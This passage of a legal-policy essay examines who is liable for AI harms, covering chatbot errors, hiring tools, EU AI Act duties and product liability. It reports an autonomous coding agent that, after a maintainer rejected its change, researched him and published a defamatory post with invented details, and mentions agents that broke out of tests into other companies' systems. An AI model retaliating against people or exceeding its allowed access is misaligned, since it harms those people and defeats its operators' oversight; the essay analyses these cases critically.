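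Shifting the burden of proof could make up for some of this. If Workday had to show that its tools did not disadvantage older applicants, as Google had to show that its most damaging claims were true, the missing ages would count against Workday rather than the plaintiffs. Requiring audits, as New York City already does for some hiring software, is another way to get the figures.

### Treating an AI as its deployer's agent

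The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, uses the Air Canada and Munich rulings to argue that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. A company is liable for mistakes made by people it hires to write summaries, and is bound by contracts its employees sign in its name. If companies could escape these duties by using AI, they would have a reason to replace people with software even when the software made more mistakes.

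Schneier also sees liability as one of the best ways for the public to demand accuracy. Tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10 per cent of Google's overviews. Applying that rate to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, Schneier calculates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The true figure is probably lower, since this assumes that every search produces an overview, but even a small fraction of that number would mean many errors. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac filed a lawsuit in Ontario after an overview falsely identified him as a sex offender.

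Lin used the word "agent" differently from Schneier. In her ruling, the possible agent is Workday, a company that people can sue and that can pay. Schneier applies the word to the software, which has no money and cannot appear in court. An injured person can often sue a human agent as well as the employer, but treating software as an agent gives them a claim only against the deployer.

The most serious objection is that the deployer may be the wrong party to hold responsible. An employer can interview a human recruiter, give instructions and ask for reasons, but it may have no way to see how a vendor's screening tool works. An employer with only 50 applicants a year also has too few cases to detect a bias. In Lin's example of the tool that secretly screens out graduates of Black colleges, a rule that held only deployers responsible would punish the employers the vendor had deceived, but not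 the vendor.

This objection is a good reason not to make the deployer solely liable, but Schneier's principle doesn't require that. The person harmed could claim against the deployer, which is usually the only company they know of, and the deployer could then recover the money from the vendor. Lin's ruling would also let an applicant sue the vendor directly. The objection is much weaker in Air Canada's case, because the airline knew its own fare policy better than any supplier could.

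Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, doubts that negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk of harm from AI agents. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, so the same claim might fail against an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly, even if the chatbot still gave one passenger in 10,000 a wrong answer. If an employee had given the wrong answer, a court could ask whether the employee had been careless. Software cannot be careless, but courts could ask whether its answer would have been careless if a person had given it. This test would fit Schneier's comparison with human staff, and the passenger's claim would no longer depend on how well the airline had tested its chatbot.

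### How contracts move the losses

The company a court orders to pay may not bear the loss, because companies use contracts to pass losses to one another. In a disclaimer, a vendor might state that it does not promise that its chatbot's answers are accurate. A cap limits what the customer can recover, often to the fees it paid over the previous year. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims, and this can protect either the vendor or the deployer.

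Suppose an airline pays a vendor C$60,000 a year for a chatbot, and the chatbot gives 1,000 passengers the same wrong answer, which costs the airline C$650 each, or C$650,000 in total. If the vendor was at fault and the contract capped its liability at one year's fees, the airline could recover C$60,000 and would bear the other C$590,000. A valid disclaimer of accuracy might leave the airline with the whole loss. If the airline had also indemnified the vendor, it would have to pay for claims passengers brought against the vendor.

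The passengers could still collect from the airline, because a contract between two companies does not normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. But the vendor would have little financial reason to correct the model, though it may be the only party able to. A large airline might negotiate better terms, while a small travel agency would probably have to accept the vendor's.

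A company that uses AI can also try to limit how far it is liable to its own customers. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the conditions on which it sells tickets, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore rejected the defence without deciding whether the terms would have protected the airline. Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers about the limits of their AI tools. A prominent warning might have made Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot less reasonable. It would matter less in a case like MacIsaac's, because people who read a false accusation may believe it despite the warning, and he never agreed to any terms.

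Banks have begun to warn customers that they use their own AI agents at their own risk. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that clients who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The European Union's new no-fault liability rules would not help these clients recover the money from the agent's maker, because the rules cover harm to people but not financial losses.

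The bank has a reasonable case, since it neither chose nor controls the agent. Schneier's principle also seems to support the bank, if the client counts as the deployer. But a client who asks an agent to pay a bill has no practical way to test the agent beforehand and cannot repair it afterwards. Visa is working with OpenAI on agents that can shop for people, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent makes a purchase its user did not want. The answer depends on whether the law treats the customer or the company offering the agent as the deployer. Neither the Air Canada nor the Munich ruling had to decide that question.

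## An AI agent whose operator could not be found

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download the library about 130 million times a month, and its maintainers review the changes that others propose to the code. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Shambaugh by name after he turned down its proposed change. Mobley, Moffatt and the Munich publishers each had a company they could sue, but Shambaugh had no idea who was running the agent.

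### The rejected code

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. An OpenClaw user describes the agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md and can then leave the agent to work for days. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent proposed its change on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers keep and discuss their code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the change. He had also set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change.

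The agent responded with a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice against AI and attributing his decision to insecurity. It had searched his past contributions and the internet for material, and presented invented details as fact. It later posted an apology but continued to submit code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

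The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh quotations that an AI tool had made up. One of the article's two reporters publicly took full responsibility, and the site fired him at the end of February, as Daring Fireball (2026) reported. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to criticise and the site had a reputation to protect, neither of which was true of the agent.

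### What the operator said

The operator came forward six days after the attack, according to Shambaugh, or more than a week after, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The operator stayed anonymous and described the agent as a "social experiment". They had told it to fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and manage its own schedule. When it reported someone's comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. Once complaints arrived, they told the agent to act more professionally and left it running.

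The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md file, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave.

GitHub's records show the agent active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an AI. An operator who ordered the attack is plainly to blame. One who did not would still bear some blame for giving an agent a combative personality, a blog and instructions to act without asking. The operator's best excuse is that the agent may have written some of the combative lines itself, since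 OpenClaw lets agents edit their own SOUL.md, but the operator had chosen not to monitor it.

Several other parties had some control over what happened.

| Party | What it controlled | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's authors | The software and the default SOUL.md | Their licence disclaims liability, and they cannot switch off other people's copies |
| Model suppliers | The language models that generated the text | The operator switched between several, so none saw all of the agent's work |
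| Plugin authors | Optional extra functions | No known part in the attack |
| GitHub | The agent's account, code requests and blog | Could suspend the account |
| The operator | The instructions, the accounts and the off switch | Explained themselves anonymously, then shut the agent down |

OpenClaw's developers use the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use and change the code for free and says the developers are not liable for any damage. This is reasonable, since few programmers would give code away if they had to pay for every stranger's misuse of it. But Shambaugh never accepted the licence, so it should not stop him from suing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that it disclaims liability across the whole chain. Shambaugh would still have to show that the developers owed him a duty of care and had broken it, which would be difficult.

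### Twenty questions

Nguyen and colleagues use the incident to try out a general account of when nobody can be held accountable. Their literature search returned 472 publications, and after screening these and following citations, they analysed 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social side. From these they derived 20 conditions in nine categories and turned each into a question. Finally, they answered the questions for OpenClaw using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis.

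| Category | What the questions ask | Conditions found |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Is a particular person accountable, and a particular organisation? Does this survive chains of models and agents? Do the rules bind powerful firms? | 4 of 4 |
| Sanction incapacity | Is the actor a legal person? Is it like a natural person? Has anyone examined the assumption that it cannot be punished? | 3 of 3 |
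| Regulatory gap | Are the laws clear? Do builders and operators engage with standards? | 2 of 2 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Can anyone explain an output, or trace a bad outcome to its source? | 2 of 2 |
| Moral incapacity | Can the system understand consequences and learn from them? | 1 of 1 |
| Temporal rationalization | Can oversight keep up, and will it last? | 2 of 2 |
| Accountability displacement | Does blame stay where it belongs? Do people judge for themselves? Can they tell the AI from a human? Can the responsible person intervene? | 3 of 4 |
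| Ideological rationalization | Do those involved avoid claiming that the system is too complex to govern? | 0 of 1 |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Does accountability survive commercial pressure? | 0 of 1 |

The total of 17 overstates the problem. Three of the conditions apply to every AI system, since none is a legal person, resembles a natural person or understands punishment. Those three would also apply to a bank's loan model or even a spreadsheet. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the count.

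One of the 17 is also doubtful. They found that people could not clearly tell the agent from a human, because it had a human name and described itself as a coding specialist. That might mislead someone who saw only its profile, but Shambaugh knew it was an AI when he closed its request, and the attack included a complaint that he did not welcome AI agents.

### Four of the conditions

Nguyen and colleagues use "recursive diffusion" to mean that the number of contributors keeps growing while the system runs, as when models train on other models' output or agents start further agents. If an agent starts three helpers, and every new helper starts three more, there are 39 helpers after three rounds. An investigator would struggle to find which of them introduced an error, but the operator is no harder to find, because all 39 still work for the person who started the first agent. The problem is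 worse if an agent recruits helpers that strangers run, and Reed and colleagues warn that some of these helpers may be untrustworthy. The evidence for recursion in OpenClaw is that an agent can rewrite its own SOUL.md and that harmful instructions planted in its memory can persist across sessions.

Nominal responsibility means that someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. A bank might list a compliance officer as the owner of its chatbot when only the product team can turn it off. If the chatbot misleads customers, the officer will have to explain a failure she had no power to stop. An auditor could test for this by asking whether the named owner can halt the system today without anyone else's permission. Nguyen and colleagues found only three passages about it in the literature and three in the interviews, the fewest for any of their 20 conditions. They detect it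 in OpenClaw because the software has no central off switch and its licence cannot be revoked. That describes the position of OpenClaw's developers fairly well, but the operator had full power to stop the agent and no public responsibility for it.

Accountability can also wear away over time, which Nguyen and colleagues call diachronic erosion. Developers hand a system on to colleagues, suppliers update its parts, and eventually the documents describe a version that nobody runs any more. One interviewee asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has been learning on its own in production for six months. MJ Rathbun's operator could not say when the lines about championing free speech and not standing down had entered SOUL.md. The file required the agent to report any changes, but the agent could edit that instruction too. The operator then deleted the agent's machine,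 "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*. This loss was avoidable, because a dated copy of each version, kept where the agent could not change it, would have shown when the lines appeared.

The last of the four is criteria disengagement, which is practitioners' lack of contact with professional standards. Professional bodies such as the ACM and IEEE publish codes of ethics, but many people who build or run AI have never come across them. This came up in 20 interview passages and in none of the 15 papers, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that scholars overlook what practitioners experience. Their search method probably explains much of the difference, since they looked for papers containing forms of the word "unaccountable". The much larger review by Deng and colleagues contains many reports that practitioners lack training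 in responsible AI.

Their evidence of disengagement around OpenClaw is that the project sets no compliance requirements and that over 26 per cent of community plugins contain security vulnerabilities. Programmers who know the standards well also write vulnerable code, so the vulnerabilities are weak evidence. A better example is that the operator either did not know or ignored matplotlib's rule about human involvement, and nobody could discipline them for it. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* draws the contrast with actuaries, who qualify through years of exams, and supposes that their profession would quickly identify and discipline a member whose agent sat the exams for them. Anyone can run an OpenClaw agent without joining a profession or having an employer.

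### "Regardless of effort"

Nguyen and colleagues say that in some arrangements, accountability cannot be achieved by any effort that leaves the arrangement unchanged. They rank the conditions that prevent accountability by how hard they are to remove. Existing measures, such as naming a responsible person within a company, can deal with some of them. Most would need new rules, a different liability regime or different incentives. A few cannot be removed, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse.

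Only those few fit the strong claim, and they matter only to someone who wants to hold the AI itself accountable. One interviewee compared AI to a dog that bites someone, who then sues the owner and not the dog. For everything else, the claim risks being true by definition. If a company names a responsible person and this works, one could say that effort succeeded or that the arrangement changed, and Nguyen and colleagues can always choose the second description.

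The older view, that barriers such as many hands can be removed, is therefore closer to that of Nguyen and colleagues than they suggest. Cooper and colleagues want strict liability, which would also change the arrangement, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves suggest liability regardless of fault where accountability is impossible. They add a warning about wasted effort. Shambaugh could not have learned who was running the agent from a better explanation of the model's output or another set of ethical guidelines.

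The incident counts against the strong claim. Nguyen and colleagues say that the operator could have prevented the attack, so someone could answer for it, but that person was hard to find. The operator eventually gave Shambaugh an explanation, although the software and its licence had not changed. This fell short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody could make the operator reply and anonymity protected them from any consequence beyond criticism.

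Legal action might have revealed who the operator was. In the United States, people can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to disclose account records. The operator had a GitHub account, used a virtual private server and relied on several model suppliers, and any of those companies might have held a payment record or a network address. The details could have turned out to be false, and a lawsuit is an expensive way for a volunteer to respond to a blog post. Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is impossible in practice, and he was unable to do it. But Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that anyone had considered a legal remedy, so this case is not evidence that one would have failed.

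### Connecting agents to people

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, make operators liable, and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. Labelling the account as an AI would have helped little here, because he already knew it was one and needed a way to link it to a person.

This could work like vehicle registration. An operator would prove their identity to a registry, which would issue the agent a number. Everyone could see the number, but only a court or regulator could obtain the name, so people could publish anonymously through an agent as long as they broke no law. Existing systems are a poor basis for this. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* observed that current methods of logging in and keeping records assume an identifiable human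 behind each action, while agents work across many tools and organisations. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative in February 2026 that makes agents' identity one of its priorities, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents at work.

The registry is weak because careless or malicious operators are the least likely to register. OpenClaw is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no registry could stop people from running it there. The duties on platforms matter more because an agent has to publish somewhere. MJ Rathbun's code requests, comments and blog all went through GitHub. A law could require such a platform to hold verified contact details for every automated account, suspend an account when a complaint about it is well founded, and preserve the account's records.

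Operators could avoid this by presenting their agents as human. To catch them, a platform would have to verify its human users too, so everyone would lose some privacy because of a small number of agents. A more limited rule would verify only accounts declared as automated and let platforms remove undeclared agents when they find them. It would miss many agents, but it would have covered MJ Rathbun, which was openly presented as an AI.

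### The defence California has removed

An operator who is found may still say that the agent acted on its own. California's AB 316 has barred this defence since January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

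Unlike the principle that an agent acts for whoever deploys it, the law also covers those who developed or modified the AI, so OpenClaw's developers and the model suppliers could not use the defence either. But the law does not make anyone liable. Claimants still have to prove their case under existing law, such as California's general duty to take ordinary care, which an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) sets out. *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

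Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and they may show that someone else was partly at fault. The exception for foreseeability could let defendants make much of the barred argument anyway. They can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but they can argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do, and often this will be true because it acted by itself. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent.

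If Shambaugh had identified the operator and sued for defamation in California, he would have had to point to false statements of fact. American law generally protects opinions, and a claim that a reviewer is insecure may well count as one. The operator could not have blamed the agent's autonomy. They could have argued that nobody would expect a bug-fixing program to attack a maintainer, but they had told it to blog frequently, answer critics without asking first and, at least in the version of SOUL.md they shared, never stand down, so a public quarrel with a maintainer was fairly easy to foresee. An operator who had given the agent a neutral personality and read its posts before they were published would have had a much better argument, and would probably have stopped the attack.

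## European Union law: duties before harm and compensation after it

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to take precautions before a risky system reaches anyone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. By contrast, California's AB 316 does not require anyone to test an AI system, and it leaves claimants to prove their case under existing law.

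### Provider and deployer

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used, such as for sorting CVs or scoring loan applicants (European Commission, *AI Act*). Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products, and because they need an outside assessment before sale (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

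Most of the work falls on the provider, the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider must:

- run a continuous process to find and reduce risks
- use relevant and representative data for training and testing
- write technical documentation showing that the system complies
- build the system so that it automatically records its operation in logs

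Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. If the system later turns out not to comply, the provider must correct it, as activeMind.legal's *Article 16* sets out.

According to Mills, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself for uses such as hiring and credit. A European equivalent of Workday would therefore certify its own screening tools, and a regulator might not read the documentation until someone complained. This self-assessment is a far weaker check than the approval of an airliner. For medical devices, an independent assessor (a notified body) usually takes part.

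The deployer has fewer duties, listed in *Article 26* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A bank that uses such a system to score loan applicants must also tell them so. That duty covers the listed uses but not medical devices, so it does not require a hospital to tell patients.

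Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the conditions for fairly blaming a supervisor such as Vasquez, but they leave out time. A trained loan officer with the power to overrule a score may still be too rushed to spot a mistake. A court might read "support" to include enough time, but the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

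### One hospital tool in three versions

Suppose a hospital buys software that examines brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the front of the queue for doctors to read. Suppose also that medical device law requires a notified body to assess the software, which makes it high-risk.

In the simplest version, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital has broken its duty if it uses the tool on a six-year-old despite instructions that say the tool is unsuitable for children. If the tool fails on a common type of scanner because the vendor never tested it on one, the vendor has broken its duty.

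In the second version, the hospital puts its own name on the tool and offers it to three smaller clinics. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the hospital then replaces the vendor as the provider of that system, even though it has not changed the code. The two may divide the provider's duties differently by contract, so the vendor could continue to maintain the documentation.

In the third version, the hospital retrains the tool on its own scans so that it also flags small bleeds. This is probably a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The hospital becomes the provider and needs a new assessment. If it had only adjusted the tool's sensitivity within a range the vendor had already assessed, it would have remained a deployer.

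| Duty | Bought | Rebranded | Substantially modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and technical documentation | Vendor | Hospital, unless the contract says otherwise | Hospital |
| Conformity assessment | Vendor | Hospital, unless the contract says otherwise | Hospital, for the changed tool |
| Building in automatic logs | Vendor | Hospital, unless the contract says otherwise | Hospital |
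| Following instructions, overseeing and monitoring | Hospital | Hospital and clinics | Hospital |
| Helping the new provider comply | Does not arise | Vendor | Vendor |

The duty in the last row matters because a hospital cannot document a model it did not build. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine the original provider for refusing. This rule should bring together some of the knowledge that Reed and colleagues found divided between developers and users. Vendors can still protect trade secrets, so there will probably be disputes about how much they must reveal.

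The rule also has an exception. A company becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general writing assistant to rank job applicants. But the assistant's developer does not have to help that company under the rule if it has clearly specified, perhaps in a single sentence in the terms of use, that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. This is fair to a developer that does not want to enter the hiring business, but it leaves the employer with all of a provider's duties and little of the knowledge needed to carry them out. The employer might still rely on a separate rule that requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs.

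### A timetable that keeps moving

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed both dates because the technical standards companies need to comply were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
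| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

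A high-risk system that a company placed on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. According to the European Union, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. The vendor of the stroke tool could therefore sell one copy in July 2028 and keep selling the unchanged tool for years. A version intended for public hospitals would probably have to comply by August 2030, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

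Most machine-learning products change frequently, so many will lose this exemption. But it gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements, because the improved version would need a full assessment.

### Compensation without proof of carelessness

A regulator's fine against the vendor does not compensate a patient whose stroke the tool missed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, gives her a claim of her own. It replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and it treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer.

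The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 onwards, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older products. The directive's original wording, "after 9 December 2026", left out products first sold on that day, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. An older AI system can still come under the new rules if an update, or its own continued learning, substantially modifies it, because the directive then treats it as a new product.

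The patient has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor did anything wrong. This would help in a case like the one Hawthorne worries about, where a company has taken all reasonable care and its AI still injures someone.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and its foreseeable misuse, including misuse caused by a user's lapse of concentration. Listing warnings does not make a dangerous product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for such behaviour, but the directive requires the manufacturer to pay compensation whether or not he was right.

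Liability without fault does not cover every error. Suppose a vendor announces that its tool misses 4 strokes in 100, tests confirm this figure, and doctors working without the tool miss 10. A patient whose stroke the tool missed has suffered from a mistake, but a court could reasonably decide that the public was not entitled to expect anything better, and that the tool was therefore not defective. Publishing the error rate would not settle the matter, because of the rule on warnings. Nor would the existence of a rival tool that missed only 1 in 100, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Judges will have to decide what error rate is acceptable, and the directive gives them little guidance on statistical products.

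Courts will also have to decide what counts as information, which the directive does not cover. The publisher of an e-book that gives the wrong dose of a drug is therefore not liable under the directive. A chatbot that gives the same wrong dose is harder to classify, because its answer is information but may come from defective software.

### Several companies and later updates

The directive deals with the problem of many hands by letting an injured person claim the whole amount from any liable company. Suppose the patient's losses come to €300,000, and a court holds both the tool's vendor and the maker of a faulty component liable. She can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can then seek a share from the other. If the component maker is bankrupt, the vendor bears that company's share as well as its own. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes her.

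This changes the hospital's position in the three versions. If it only bought the tool, it is not a manufacturer, and the patient would have to sue it under national medical negligence law. If it sold the tool under its own name, she could claim from it without proving fault. ActuIA draws the same conclusion for companies that sell another firm's AI agent under their own brand. An agreement with the vendor to leave the AI Act's duties where they were would not reduce the hospital's liability to her. If the hospital substantially modified the tool, it is also a manufacturer, but it can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part its changes did not affect.

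Hopkins and colleagues' imagined sepsis case is harder. In it, an update to another company's transcription software causes errors in the sepsis model's output. If the transcription software is defective, its maker is liable. A court would also ask whether the model's developer should have foreseen the effect of poor transcripts. A patient could sue both companies without first finding out which was at fault, but she would need some evidence against each.

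Manufacturers of ordinary goods can avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. A software maker that still controls its product cannot use this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a company that stops issuing them may have to pay for any resulting harm. A user who carelessly fails to install an update may receive less compensation.

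A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. A company's own ignorance is no excuse, but makers of new kinds of AI will surely rely on this defence. Member states may exclude it for certain products. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which would protect many volunteer programmers. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

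### Proving a defect inside a model

Suppose the tool put the patient's scan at the back of the queue, a doctor read it five hours later, and the patient suffered lasting brain damage. A second doctor says the clot was clearly visible on the scan. The patient has no access to the vendor's tests, but if her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents, and it can require the vendor to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

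The court must presume that the tool was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence
- she shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, as brain damage is typical of late treatment, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If the vendor discloses everything but the evidence is so technical that proof would still be excessively difficult, she need only show that the tool was probably defective or that the defect probably caused her injury. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so this lower standard could decide many AI cases. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the doctor would not have read the scan any sooner if the tool had flagged it.

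The AI Act's delay weakens the second of these presumptions. The directive lists missing logs as an example of a breach that can lead a court to presume a defect, but the AI Act does not require the stroke tool to keep logs until August 2028. Until then, the patient would have to find a breach of some other rule, perhaps in medical device law.

Even when the tool keeps logs, the patient may not get them, because the hospital holds them and the directive harmonises disclosure by the company she is suing but not by third parties. She has three years to bring a claim from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act requires the hospital to keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if their purpose requires it, so they could be gone if her lawyer first asks for them in the second year.

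### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the loss of private data such as family photographs. They can also claim for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim on their own, and companies cannot claim at all.

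Herzberg's family and the victims of the Florida crash suffered the kinds of harm the directive covers. It would not compensate a European in the position of Mobley, Moffatt or Shambaugh, or the Munich publishers or the loan applicant. They would have to rely on other rights to compensation, which the directive does not affect.

| Loss | Other law that may apply |
|---|---|
| Refusal of a job or loan because of race or sex | Equality law |
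| Money lost through a chatbot's wrong answer | Contract, consumer or negligence law |
| Misuse of personal data | The General Data Protection Regulation |
| A false accusation in an AI summary | Laws protecting reputation |

Equality law helps claimants because once they show facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. EU equality law covers race and sex in both employment and services, but age and disability only in employment, although national law often goes further. The loan applicant who spent a year nursing a parent has no obvious claim, since caring for a relative is not itself a protected characteristic. She could argue that the model disadvantages women, who more often leave work to care for relatives, but she would need figures to support this.

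The amended AI Act could help her get them. According to the European Union, national bodies that enforce equality law can request the documents that companies keep under the Act through the authority that supervises those companies. This power will be of limited use until December 2027, when providers must begin to keep the documents. The Act also lets providers and deployers use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to check their systems for bias. This removes an excuse for not testing, though it does not require anyone to test.

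Data protection law offers the applicant another route. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, which gives people a right to contest it. Purely financial losses are the hardest to recover where there is no contract. German negligence law, for example, generally covers harm to health and property but not financial loss alone.

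### Which countries are ready

A directive, unlike a regulation, takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

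A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient injured before the late national law takes effect might have to sue under the country's 1988 law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. This might let them treat software as a product, but probably not create the new presumptions. The patient might also be able to sue the state for its delay, but that would require a second lawsuit.

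### The withdrawn directive and the October debate

The Commission tried to address some of these gaps in 2022, when it proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. The directive would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which could have included claims for discrimination and financial loss. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault.

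The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, officially because member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Some members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems.

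Parliament debated the matter on 22 October 2026, and the centrist parties backing Commission president Ursula von der Leyen were divided. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had also repeatedly said the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

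The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German centre-right politician, has also pointed to gaps in the law.

Kokalari has a good point about timing, because the revised Product Liability Directive had not begun to apply when Parliament met and nobody could know how courts would use it. But the AI Act is a weak answer to a demand for compensation, because its fines go to public funds rather than to the people harmed. Waiting for the Act to take full effect would not give the loan applicant a claim for her losses.

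Van Sparrentak's comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because the revised directive already treats the maker of an AI product that injures someone much like the maker of a charger. The gap is in liability for harms that chargers seldom cause, such as discrimination. Reviving the 2022 proposal would make such harms easier to prove but would not create liability without fault. The Socialists and Greens would so need a more ambitious law to hold AI companies to the standard they describe.

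Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development, and the case for new rules is stronger here. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products that someone has put on the market or into service. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents.

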